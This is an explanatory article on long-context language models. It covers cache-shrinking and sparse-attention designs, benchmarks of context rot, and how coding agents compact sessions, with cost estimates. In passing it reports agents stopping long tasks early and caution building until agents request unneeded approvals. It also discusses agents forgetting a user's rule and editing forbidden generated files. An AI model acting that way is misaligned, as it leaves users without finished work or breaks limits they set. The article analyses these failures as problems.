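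The Qwen results show that a model can do much worse on some tasks beyond its trained length. The last stage of pretraining used sequences of 256K tokens, and the team then tested the model at up to a million. In one test, MRCR, a long conversation contains eight similar requests, and the model must give the answer to a particular one. The model scored 96.0 at 128K tokens and 93.0 at 256K, then 40.5 at 512K and 26.4 at a million. A version with full attention fell even further. Harder searches would lower the scores somewhat at any length, but the score fell 3 points with one doubling and more than 50 with the next, which suggests that the trained length matters a great deal. On RULER, another set of long-context tests, the model still scored 93.0 beyond 512K, so the failure depends on the task.

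Little text is suitable for training at a million tokens, since most books are far shorter. Developers fill long training sequences by packing several documents into each. The DeepSeek models mask attention between the documents in a sequence, so a token in one document can't attend to tokens in another. A sequence of a million tokens may then contain nothing that teaches the model to use information from half a million tokens earlier.

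Even a long document may teach a model little about using distant text. The last few paragraphs of a novel are usually enough to predict the next word, and the model gains almost nothing from recalling a detail 300,000 tokens earlier. Dependence over such distances is more common in large codebases, where a call in one file relies on a definition in another, and in the records of long agent sessions. DeepSeek's developers gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports, which have more internal structure than most web pages but rarely come near a million tokens. For a later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), they also generated agent tasks automatically on a large scale. They raised the sequence length to a million tokens after 34 trillion of the model's 45 trillion training tokens, so about a quarter of the pretraining used that length.

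### Smaller caches and sparse attention

Developers can shrink the cache by reducing any factor in the formula. Llama 3 70B already reduces the number of key-value heads to 8 by having its 64 query heads share keys and values in groups of eight. Without sharing, the cache for a million tokens would take 2.6 TB instead of 328 GB.

DeepSeek-V4 takes this to the extreme, with one entry of 512 numbers that serves all the query heads in a layer as both key and value. It also stores fewer entries than there are tokens. Most of its layers alternate between two methods:

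- Compressed sparse attention merges the cache entries of every 4 tokens into one, using a weighted average that the model learns. A small indexer then scores the merged entries against the current token, and attention uses only those with the highest scores, 1,024 of them in the Pro version.
- Heavily compressed attention merges every 128 tokens into one entry and uses all the results.

With a million tokens in the context, the first method chooses its 1,024 entries from about 250,000, while the second goes through all of its roughly 7,800. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, which preserves the detail of nearby text. At that length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needed, even though V3.2 already used sparse attention. Its cache is about 2% of the size required by a common design with 8 key-value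 heads of dimension 128 in every layer.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stores even less, 890 bytes per token, a figure that can be calculated from its published design. Only four of its 40 layers store their own long-range entries. Another 34 reuse those entries, and the first two use only nearby text. Three of the four storing layers keep one entry for every two tokens and the fourth keeps one for every token, which makes 2.5 entries per token. Each entry takes 256 bytes for 512 half-byte numbers, 32 bytes for scaling factors and 68 bytes for an index key. The total is 2.5 × (256 + 32 + 68) = 890 bytes per token.

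| Model | Year | Cache per token | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 4.7 MB | 4.7 TB |
| Llama 3 70B | 2024 | 328 KB | 328 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2026 | about 3.6 KB | about 3.6 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 890 bytes | 0.89 GB |

The first two rows apply the formula to lengths that those models couldn't handle. The DeepSeek rows leave out the caches for the latest 128 tokens, which stay the same size however long the context gets.

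The newer model also needs nearly half as much computation to process its input. Its upper 20 layers derive their long-range entries from the output of the 20th layer, so most input tokens pass through only the lower half of the network. When the context grows 256-fold, from 4K tokens to a million, the computation for each new token rises by only a quarter.

These savings risk losing information the model needs. An attention layer can't use an entry that the indexer did not select, and merging entries may blur an important token, such as the "never" in an instruction. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports no systematic loss in the team's own tests but warns that selection errors could still reduce the model's abilities in situations those tests did not cover.

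### Layers with a fixed-size state

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the model that the Qwen Team describes, avoids a growing cache altogether in three of every four layers. These layers use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a matrix *S* of fixed size instead of separate entries for each token. For every new token, the layer computes a key *k*, a value *v* and a query *q*, then updates the matrix in four steps:

1. It multiplies the whole matrix by a number α between 0 and 1, so everything stored there fades a little: *S*′ = α*S*.
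2. It looks up what the matrix already holds under the new key, *S*′ᵀ*k*, and subtracts this from the new value to get the difference *e*.
3. It adds a correction, scaled by a second number β between 0 and 1: *S*″ = *S*′ + β*k**e*ᵀ.
4. It reads its output from the updated matrix with the query: *S*″ᵀ*q*.

The matrix takes up as much memory after a million tokens as after a hundred, and the work per token also stays constant. In exchange, the layer gradually loses stored information. If α were always 0.999, about 37% of a stored value would remain after 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01% after 10,000. The model computes α from each token, so it can keep α close to 1 while the information is still useful. The matrix also has limited capacity. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be fully independent of one another, and beyond that, new entries interfere with old ones.

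In the debugging session described earlier, the rule against editing generated files might fade from these layers by step 400. The remaining quarter of the layers use attention and still hold the rule's keys and values. The Qwen Team kept attention in those layers because a fixed-size memory can hardly retrieve individual tokens exactly.

The team compared designs by training three otherwise similar models with 25 billion weights. The model with Gated DeltaNet averaged 53.8 on nine benchmarks, against 49.9 for full attention in every layer and 51.2 for a mix of full attention and layers limited to the latest 128 tokens. So the fixed-size state did not reduce general ability. But the team trained these models on sequences of at most 32K tokens, and the benchmarks cover knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code, so the comparison is weak evidence about forgetting in a long session.

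In the remaining layers, the Qwen Team replaced full attention with a sparse version late in training. It averages the keys in each block of 4 tokens, scores these averages against the current token and selects up to 512 blocks. Attention then works on the original tokens in those blocks, up to 2,048 in total. Unlike DeepSeek's merging, this doesn't shrink the stored cache of these layers, because any block might be needed later. But at a million tokens, the attention layers run 7.6 times as fast as full attention when reading and 4.9 times as fast when generating. The speed-up for the whole model is smaller, since attention is only part of its work.

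To adapt the model to sparse attention, the team first trained only the scoring part to imitate full attention, on about 2 billion tokens, then trained all the parts together on about 200 billion more. In tests on a smaller model, switching to sparse attention without the joint training clearly lowered performance.

### Window sizes since 2020

Context windows grew almost 500-fold between 2020 and 2024. Google introduced Gemini 1.5 Pro in February 2024, and TechTarget's *What Google Gemini AI updates mean for software developers* describes its million-token window. Other companies took longer to reach that length. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had a window of 400,000 tokens in late 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 'Garlic' with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*. Anthropic made a million tokens generally available in March 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic launches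 1M-token context window on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* (2026).

| Model | Year | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 2,048 |
| GPT-4 (standard version) | 2023 | 8,192 |
| Claude 2.1 | 2023 | 200,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 400,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | 1,050,000 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | 1,048,576 |

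Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, these companies' newest top models, also have windows of roughly a million tokens. Smaller models can have much smaller windows. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a page comparing several of its models, lists 200,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Not all of an advertised window is available for input. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, which leaves 128,000 for the output. According to Yang's (杨, 2026) *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线，输出词元上限 100 万个*, Gemini 4 Argon can write up to a million tokens in one response, but its input, reasoning and output share a single window.

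### Why the figure has stayed near a million

A few models have had longer context windows. Google offered two million tokens with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, and Meta advertised ten million for Llama 4 Scout in 2025. Neither started a trend, and some of the reasons have to be inferred.

At 890 bytes per token, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need only about 9 GB of long-range cache for ten million tokens, yet its developers kept the window at one million, so memory alone can't explain the limit. The developers present the smaller cache mainly as a way to lower the cost of running agents, since the same hardware can then serve more sessions at once. Most of the sessions that Zhu and colleagues recorded never filled their context window, so a longer one would have helped little. The few that did fill it may be the most valuable, and longer tasks will make them more common.

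Computation is also an obstacle, even with sparse attention, because the model has to score all the candidates before a layer can select the best entries. Scoring in Qwen's design takes a quarter of the comparisons that an uncompressed index would need, but the number still grows with the square of the length. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash limits most of the scoring in its upper layers to 16,384 candidates, but the first of those layers still scans the whole context. Reading ten million tokens instead of one million would multiply the work of such full scans by a hundred. It would also cost the user $80 each time, at the price of $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

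Training is probably the hardest obstacle, because better engineering can reduce the compute that attention needs but can't supply texts millions of tokens long in which the end depends on the beginning. Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on sequences of 256K tokens and relied on the model to generalise to sequences 40 times as long. Qwen's scores at two and four times the trained length show how risky that is. A provider can advertise a longer context window just by accepting longer inputs, but developers who fill it need a model that can still find the relevant text.

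## Why accuracy falls as the window fills

A provider can state a model's context window exactly, but testers have to measure its effective context window. They usually choose a pass mark, run the same kind of task at increasing lengths, and take the longest length before the model's score drops below the mark. The result depends on both the task and the pass mark.

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 with a window of about a million tokens. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of published scores, gives its results on MRCR, the test in which a model has to tell eight similar requests apart. GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% with 4K to 8K tokens, 86.0% with 64K to 128K, 79.3% with 128K to 256K, 57.5% with 256K to 512K, and 36.6% with 512K to a million. With a pass mark of 85%, its effective window is 128K tokens, about an eighth of the advertised one. With a mark of 50%, it is 512K. The survey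 also repeats a rule of thumb that the effective window is 60–70% of the nominal one, but no fixed fraction fits these results, because the fraction changes with the pass mark.

The earlier GPT-5.2 had seemed to lose almost no accuracy as its window filled, mainly because OpenAI's results for it stopped at 256K. Up to that length, the two models' scores never differed by more than 2.3 points.

### Attention spread over more tokens

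An attention head turns its relevance scores into shares that add up to 1, using a function called softmax. If the scores are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, token *i* gets the share

*e*^*s*ᵢ / Σ *e*^*s*ⱼ

where the sum runs over all the tokens the head can attend to. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 8 and *n* irrelevant ones have a score of 0. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, the relevant token's share is 2,981 / (2,981 + *n*).

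| Irrelevant tokens | Share of the relevant token |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 74.9% |
| 10,000 | 23.0% |
| 100,000 | 2.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

Each irrelevant token takes little attention, but together they take it away from the relevant one. To keep the relevant token's share of attention constant, its score has to rise by about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) each time the context becomes ten times as long. But a given model's scores have an upper limit, so every token's share must shrink toward zero if the context keeps growing, as Veličković and colleagues proved in *Softmax Is Not Enough* (2024).

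The proof doesn't establish whether a million tokens is already too many. A model has many heads in many layers, and it may be enough for one of them to focus sharply. The contributions of unrelated tokens also partly cancel out, so later layers can sometimes pick up a signal that gets only 3% of the attention. Sparse attention reduces the crowding directly, since a layer that selects 1,024 entries divides its attention among about a thousand candidates however long the context is, but the selection step then has to find the right entry.

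### Similar passages, position and training

Similar but irrelevant passages lower accuracy more than unrelated text does. In the example above, a token with a score of 7 takes as much attention as 1,097 tokens with a score of 0. Adding seven such near matches to the context with 1,000 irrelevant tokens reduces the relevant token's share from 74.9% to 25.6%. Coding sessions often produce near matches. After an afternoon, the history may contain six versions of the same function and a dozen test reports that differ by a line or two, with only the latest of each still current.

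Many models also use the beginning and end of a context better than the middle. Training rewards attention to nearby words because they are usually the most helpful for predicting the next one, and this favors the end. The beginning benefits because every later token can attend to it, so the model has many chances to carry its content forward. The strength of these effects varies between models.

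A model can learn to sharpen its scores for longer contexts, but only if its training includes enough long texts in which distant passages matter. Qwen's steep drop on MRCR beyond its trained length fits this explanation.

One experiment suggests that crowding is only part of the cause. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025), Du, Tian and colleagues tested five models on mathematics, question-answering and coding tasks padded with extra text. Performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even when the models could recite all the relevant information. It still fell when the team replaced the padding with blank space, and even when they masked it so that the models could attend only to the relevant tokens, which removed the competition for attention. So removing distracting text from a context will help, but perhaps less than the softmax calculation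 implies.

### From one planted sentence to scattered evidence

In 2023, the developer Greg Kamradt popularised a test called "needle in a haystack". He hid a sentence about the best thing to do in San Francisco in a long collection of essays and asked models to find it. Claude 2.1 did poorly, but Anthropic raised its score from 27% to 98% by starting the model's answer with a sentence that pointed to the most relevant passage. Evidently, the model could already find the hidden sentence but had not used it. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed such tests almost perfectly at a million tokens, and the tests were no longer useful for comparing good models. They are easy because the hidden sentence is unrelated to the text around it and shares words with the question.

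*Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models with more confusing surrounding text. The team gave them a question and up to 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it was tenth and 63.2% when it came last. Without any passages, it got 56.1% right from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the right passage was tenth.

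*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tests more than finding one passage. In some tests, a model has to find several planted items at once. In others, it has to follow a chain of assignments, such as *b* = *a* and *c* = *b*, to find every variable with a certain value, or identify the most frequent words in a long list. The pass mark was 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4K tokens. GPT-4's score fell from 96.6% at 4K to 81.2% at 128K, and its effective window was 64K, half of what OpenAI advertised. Only about half the models in the original study passed at 32K, although all of them were advertised as handling at least that length.

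*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) then removed the words shared by the question and the planted sentence. The sentence might say that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. A model can answer only if it has learned that the opera house is in Dresden and makes that connection while searching. At 32K tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half their scores on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the better models, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

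This is much closer to what a programmer needs. A rule against editing "generated files" may share no words with the path of the file an agent is about to change.

Hong, Troynikov and Huber popularised the term context rot with their 2025 report of that name for Chroma, a company that makes search software for AI systems. They tested 18 models on tasks that stayed equally simple while the input grew:

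- The less the planted sentence resembled the question, the faster accuracy fell with length.
- Adding one near match, such as writing advice from a professor when the question was about a classmate's, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.
- Models did better when the team shuffled the surrounding sentences into nonsense than when the text read normally. The report has no firm explanation for this.
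- On questions about past chats, models did better with the few hundred relevant tokens than with the full history of about 113,000.

A company that sells search has an interest in showing that long contexts work badly, but other studies suggest the same thing. Accuracy on CL-bench also fell as inputs got longer, although the longer documents may simply have been harder.

### How the current tests work

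MRCR stands for multi-round coreference resolution. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the idea in 2024, and laboratories now mostly report a version that OpenAI published. One item works like this:

1. The context is a long conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. Eight of the requests are identical, for example "write a poem about otters", and each gets a different poem.
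2. Other requests are similar, such as an essay about otters or a poem about bridges. They fill the conversation up to the chosen length.
3. The last message asks for one particular poem, say the sixth about otters, with a random code in front of it.
4. A program compares the answer with the original poem character by character and gives a score between 0 and 1. An answer without the code gets 0.

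Searching by content finds eight poems that match equally well, so the model has to work out which came sixth and copy it without mixing in lines from the others. A model that found all eight poems but picked one at random would score at least 12.5%, which is a useful baseline for judging the lowest scores.

GraphWalks, another OpenAI test, fills the context with a list of connections between points. Each point has a random string of letters and digits as its name, so neither meaning nor general knowledge helps. Using letters instead, a tiny version might contain

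A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E, E→A

In the "parents" task, the model must list every point that connects to a given one. For D, the answer is B and C, and finding them takes one pass through the list. In the breadth-first task, the model must list every point a certain number of steps from a starting point. From A, one step leads to B and C, and two steps lead to D and E. A model that overlooks A→C never looks for connections from C, so it misses E as well.

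GraphWalks scores use F1, which combines two proportions: precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it found. It is

*F*1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that answers only D has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67.

Breadth-first search is demanding because errors accumulate. If a model gets each lookup right 99% of the time and the search takes 50 of them, it completes the whole search without an error only about 61% of the time. (A coding agent could avoid the problem by saving the list to a file and writing a short program, but the test measures what the model can do by reading.)

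### Scores at a million tokens

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The table lists results at about a million tokens, as percentages for MRCR with eight needles and as F1 times 100 for GraphWalks. A dash means no figure is included.

| Model | MRCR | GraphWalks, parents | GraphWalks, breadth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.4 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24.5 | – | – |
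| GPT-5.4 | 36.6 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 71.1 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 83.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 97.5 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | – | – |

The first five rows come from *Long Context Benchmarks*. The figures for Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 come from Anthropic, and those for the last two models from OpenAI. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5, with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's MRCR figures cover inputs between 512K and a million tokens, so they are somewhat easier to achieve than scores at a full million.

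Small differences between companies' scores are unreliable because test conditions vary. *Long Context Benchmarks* found three published MRCR scores for GPT-5.2 at around 256K tokens, 77.0, 70.0 and 63.9, which differed in who ran the test and how they averaged the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10.8 at 256K tokens but higher at a million. Still, averaging methods alone can't explain a gap as wide as the one between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Both models accepted a million tokens, yet Gemini 3 Pro did only about twice as well as picking one of the eight poems at random.

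OpenAI's own results give the cleanest comparison. Between 256K and 512K tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 57.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 91.5 and GPT-6 Astra 100.0. If 85% counts as a pass, the effective window on this test grew from 128K tokens to the full million within a year. Each score is the model's best at any reasoning effort, so a user who chooses a cheaper setting may get worse results. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison took the Astra result as a sign that OpenAI may have overcome a persistent problem with long contexts.

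He may be right about finding and copying a passage, but models still lose accuracy with length when they do several dependent lookups. On breadth-first search, Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256K tokens to 79.4 at a million, and Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 18 points higher on the parents task than on breadth-first search, so most of its remaining difficulty at that length seems to lie in combining what it finds. The main long-context results in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra are from MRCR, which doesn't test whether a model can combine what it finds.

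The progress also weakens the idea that attention makes context rot inevitable, because any successor to GPT-5.4 with standard attention uses the same softmax formula. Better training, more reasoning before the answer and design changes could all have contributed, but OpenAI doesn't say how much each did.

### Old instructions late in a session

A model has to follow a rule without being reminded of it, whereas in a retrieval test the last message specifies what to look for. Suppose that at step 400 of the earlier debugging session, a test report points to an error in a generated file. The report doesn't mention that the developer restricted edits to that file in the first message. The model has to recall that rule unprompted, recognise that it applies and give it priority over the obvious fix. A model could score 100% on MRCR and still fail at any of these. In much shorter contexts, Zhong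 and colleagues found the same gap between stating rules and applying them.

A rule also has to hold every time it applies. An agent that follows a rule 99.9% of the time has about a 67% chance of never breaking it in a session where it applies 400 times. This estimate is rough, because real occasions are not independent and some make a violation more likely than others, but it shows why a small error rate can matter in a long session.

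In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), the team split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39% lower than when models received everything at once. The conversations were short, so length did not cause the drop. Models tended to guess at a solution too early and keep it after later messages contradicted it.

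A model may find it even harder to leave behind an abandoned approach than to remember an old rule. The copying that makes in-context learning work also encourages a model to continue patterns in its history, so three failed attempts to change the date code serve as examples that encourage a fourth. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes this behavior in an agent playing *Pokémon*. Once its context had grown well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. The report calls the observation anecdotal.

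*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested a related effect under controlled conditions. Models were given all the numbers and the method, and had to keep a running total over many turns. When the team planted wrong totals in the history, the models made more errors in later turns, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. That is encouraging for current coding agents, most of which reason, though recalculating a wrong total is easier than giving up a mistaken theory about a bug.

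Most of the available evidence about agents in 2026 comes from the companies that sell them, and it is mainly descriptive. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes treated a new message during a task as a new goal and lost track of the original request or earlier constraints, and that GPT-6 Astra does this less. Anthropic says that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. Its window holds only one million, so the claim must also cover tasks whose full history no longer fits. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.2 sometimes ends its turn before finishing a long task, for instance by listing what remains or stopping at an ordinary timeout. This happens more often at low and medium effort, which suggests that length is only part of the cause. The guide also warns of a problem opposite to forgetting a prohibition, in which caution builds up until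 agents ask for approvals they don't need.

One measurement comes from Wang and colleagues' staged email sessions, where the agent never broke its rule while the history was intact. But the experiment covered one clear rule and one model, and it was designed to study compaction. A direct test of whether a model still obeys a rule late in a session would keep the full history, use the same rule and temptation each time, and vary only the amount of work between them. Without such results, a developer can't infer from a high retrieval score that a model will still follow an instruction at step 400. Repeating the rule close to the action it governs uses few tokens and avoids much of the risk. Some harnesses also compact a session well before its window is full, which shortens the context but may remove the rule.

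## How coding agents compact a session and what each compaction costs

A harness compacts a session between two calls to the model, and the agent continues as if the shorter history were the full record. Tirmazi and colleagues found much the same procedure in the coding agents Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode. Each compaction takes time and money, but so does putting it off, because the model rereads the whole history on every call.

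### One compaction in order

Suppose the debugging agent described earlier runs in Claude Code, on a model with a 200,000-token window. *Context & Autocompact*, an analysis of Claude Code's source code, gives most of the numbers for this case, and Anthropic describes the summarising request and what happens after it.

1. The harness estimates the size of the context. It takes the token counts that the service returned for earlier calls and assumes one token per four characters for newer messages.
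2. At about 167,000 tokens, it starts to compact. The summarising call has to fit in the window too, so the harness reserves 20,000 tokens for the summary and another 13,000 as a margin.
3. It sends the model the system prompt, the tool definitions and the history, followed by an instruction to summarise.
4. The model writes the summary in one response, without using tools. If this fails three times in a row, the harness stops trying.
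5. The harness puts the summary in place of the message history. The system prompt and tool definitions stay word for word, and the harness reads the project's memory files from disk again.
6. The next call contains all of this, up to five recently used files (at most 5,000 tokens of each) and the latest message.

The reserve of 20,000 tokens is generous, since all but one in 10,000 summaries were 17,400 tokens or shorter, and many are probably far shorter. In an example from Anthropic's *Context editing*, an agent reads a directory of files to write a report, and compaction shrinks its history from nearly 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 3,000. The summary includes the task, the number of files analysed so far (52), a few findings such as three outdated dependencies, the next steps and the user's preferred format. The retention ratio, the compacted history's length divided by the original's,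 is about 2–3%.

### What the summarising prompt asks for

The same Anthropic guide prints the full summarising prompt of its software kit for developers. It asks for five parts:

- the task, including any constraints the user set
- the current state, including the files changed
- discoveries, including approaches that failed and why
- next steps
- context to preserve, such as preferences and promises to the user

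This list covers all three lessons from the debugging session. The rule against editing generated files is a constraint, the reverted change to the date code is a failed approach, and the cause of the unreliable test is a discovery.

Other prompts are less specific. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a service that summarises sessions on Anthropic's servers. The default prompt is a request for anything helpful, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no mention of restrictions from the user. If a developer supplies different instructions, they replace the default prompt completely. The guide's example of custom instructions covers only code snippets, variable names and technical decisions, so a developer who copied it would no longer be asking for next steps or the user's rules.

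Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026) compares a good summary to a briefing from one shift to the next. Pi, Earendil's coding agent, uses a prompt that asks for a summary with sections for the goal, progress and key decisions. It keeps about the last 20,000 tokens of messages, usually 5 to 20 turns, word for word instead of summarizing them. The agent therefore still has the exact text of its latest error message, which it is likely to need next, but it loses an instruction from the start of the session unless the summary includes it.

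### How five agents differ

The table combines the findings of Tirmazi and colleagues with the descriptions of Claude Code and Pi above.

| Agent | When it summarises | What it does first | What replaces the history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | At a threshold set for each model, below the window | Nothing | A summary |
| Claude Code | At about 167,000 of 200,000 tokens | Shrinks large tool results and clears old ones | A summary, with some recent files |
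| Gemini CLI | At an adjustable share of the window | Nothing | A structured summary in XML, a format with labelled fields |
| OpenCode | When the history exceeds the usable window | Can clear old tool results | A summary |
| Pi | Near the limit, normally after a turn ends | Nothing | A summary of older messages, then the recent ones unchanged |

Clearing tool results takes little compute because it doesn't require a call to the model. Most of the tokens in a coding session come from files and command output, and the agent can usually read a file or run a command again.

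Claude Code clears old results in two ways, according to *Context Compaction in Claude Code*. While the server still has the session cached, the harness removes old results by editing the cache. After a long pause the cache has expired, so the harness edits the messages instead. Claude Code can also keep running notes in the background and use them as the summary, which avoids a separate call to write one.

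### Compaction services from OpenAI and Anthropic

Agent developers don't have to write this procedure themselves. OpenAI lets them set a threshold in an ordinary request. If the context crosses it, the server compacts the history partway through the response and then continues. Developers can also request compaction whenever they choose, or send a whole context to a separate service that returns a shorter one. The context they send must still fit in the window, so they have to send it before the session overflows.

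OpenAI returns the compacted history as an encrypted item, sometimes along with original messages it kept. The item carries over earlier state and reasoning, but people can't read it, so a developer can't check whether the rule about generated files survived. Pi stores its summaries as plain text, so a developer can check and correct them, and a different model can use them if the user switches.

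Anthropic's threshold-based compaction service runs at 150,000 tokens by default and accepts any threshold of 50,000 or more. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* now recommends a newer version, in which the agent's code controls when to request a summary. This version can keep recent turns word for word and run in the background while the session continues.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's program for testing models, can use either company's service. By default, it compacts when the context fills 90% of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. If the model has a tool for saving notes, Inspect warns it before compacting so that it can save what it needs.

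### Prompt caching

Without prompt caching, an agent would pay the full input price for its entire history at every call. With it, the provider reuses its earlier work on an unchanged beginning of the context and charges less for those tokens. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists these prices for Claude Fable 5.2:

| Tokens | Price per million |
|---|---|
| Ordinary input | $8.00 |
| Input written to the cache for five minutes | $10.00 |
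| Input written to the cache for an hour | $16.00 |
| Input read from the cache | $0.20 |
| Output | $40.00 |

Input read from the cache costs a fortieth as much as ordinary input, compared with a tenth on most older Claude models. The cache expires after five minutes or an hour, but each use restarts the timer, so an agent that never pauses longer than that can keep it indefinitely.

The provider can reuse its cache only up to the first token that differs. If a harness changes one word 10,000 tokens into a 200,000-token history, the provider has to process the last 190,000 tokens again. Beyond the first layer of the network, each token's key and value contain information from the tokens before it, so they are no longer valid once an earlier token changes. Compaction therefore loses the cache even for the messages it keeps. Pi retains recent messages unchanged, but they now follow a summary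 instead of the original history.

That loss costs little because the new history is short. Writing 20,000 tokens to the cache costs $0.20. Changing something near the beginning of a history that stays long costs much more. If a harness clears 5,000 tokens of old tool results near the start of a 100,000-token history, it has to write the other 95,000 tokens to the cache again, which costs about $0.93 more than reading them. The shorter history then saves a tenth of a cent per call, so the clearing pays for itself after about 930 calls. Clearing 60,000 tokens at once pays for itself after about 33 calls. For this reason, Anthropic's clearing service lets developers set a minimum amount to clear each time.

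Caching also affects the price of the summary. Claude Code's summarising request starts with the same text as the session's other calls, so it reads the history from the cache. Reading 200,000 tokens this way costs $0.04. If the user has been away long enough for the cache to expire, the input for the same request costs $1.60. Compacting before a long break is therefore cheaper than compacting after it, and Claude Code can compact some long sessions automatically while they are idle.

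Pi's request uses a different system prompt, so it can't reuse the session's cache, but it can use a cheaper model. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, reading 180,000 tokens would cost $0.36 and writing a 20,000-token summary would cost $0.20. The $0.56 total is less than the $0.80 it would cost to write the summary alone with Fable 5.2, though the cheaper model may write a worse summary.

Slow tools can also let the cache expire. A five-minute cache is timed from the start of a request, so it expires during a test suite that takes six minutes. The next request then has to write the whole history to the cache again, which costs $2 at 200,000 tokens. The one-hour cache may well be worth its higher price in long sessions with slow tests.

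### What an 800-turn session costs

Cached reading is cheap per token, but a long session does a lot of it. If each turn adds *g* tokens and makes one call to the model, the amount of history reread over *n* turns is

*g* × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1)) = *g* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

Doubling the number of turns therefore roughly quadruples the rereading. Over 800 turns of 1,000 tokens each, the model rereads a total of 319.6 million tokens, which costs about $64 at Fable 5.2's price for cached reading. The last turn alone accounts for 799,000 of those tokens and $0.16 of the cost. Without caching, the same rereading would cost more than $2,500.

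Now suppose the harness compacts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 200,000. The first compaction comes after 200 turns. The next ones follow every 180 turns, because the history starts again from 20,000. There are four, after turns 200, 380, 560 and 740. The rereading comes to

- 19.9 million tokens in the first 200 turns
- 59.1 million in the next three stretches of 180 turns
- 3.0 million in the last 60 turns

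The total is 82 million tokens, or $16.40.

The full comparison also assumes that the model writes 200 of the 1,000 tokens in each turn, that the rest are tool results, and that the five-minute cache never expires. It assumes the model writes all 20,000 tokens of each compacted history, which puts the price of a summary at the high end. It ignores the system prompt and tool definitions because they are the same in both cases. Under these assumptions, each summary costs $0.04 for reading the history, $0.80 for writing the summary and $0.20 for putting it into the cache.

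The agent may also have to reread files that the summary doesn't cover. The last column of the table assumes it spends 30 extra turns after each compaction rereading 30,000 tokens. The session grows to 920 turns but still needs only four compactions.

| Cost | No compaction | Four compactions | Four compactions and rereading files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading the history | $63.92 | $16.40 | $19.75 |
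| Producing the summaries | – | $3.36 | $3.36 |
| Caching the summaries | – | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| Caching new tokens | $8.00 | $8.00 | $9.20 |
| Other output | $6.40 | $6.40 | $7.36 |
| Total | $78.32 | $34.96 | $40.47 |

Compaction cuts the bill by about 55%, or by about 48% when the extra reading is included. Under these assumptions, forgetting adds about $1.40 in extra turns per compaction, more than the $0.84 cost of the summary. But an extra turn costs less than five cents on average, so the agent would have to waste more than 900 turns to lose the whole saving. The calculation leaves out mistakes, such as editing a file that the developer had ruled out, and one could easily cost more than the $43 saved.

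The uncompacted session is realistic because 800,000 tokens fit in Fable 5.2's window. If Claude Code keeps the same reserves in a million-token window, it won't summarise until about 967,000 tokens, so a user who never compacts or clears the session will pay for all of the rereading. Anthropic says unexpectedly high Claude Code bills almost always come from very long sessions that the user never cleared.

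### Surcharges for long requests

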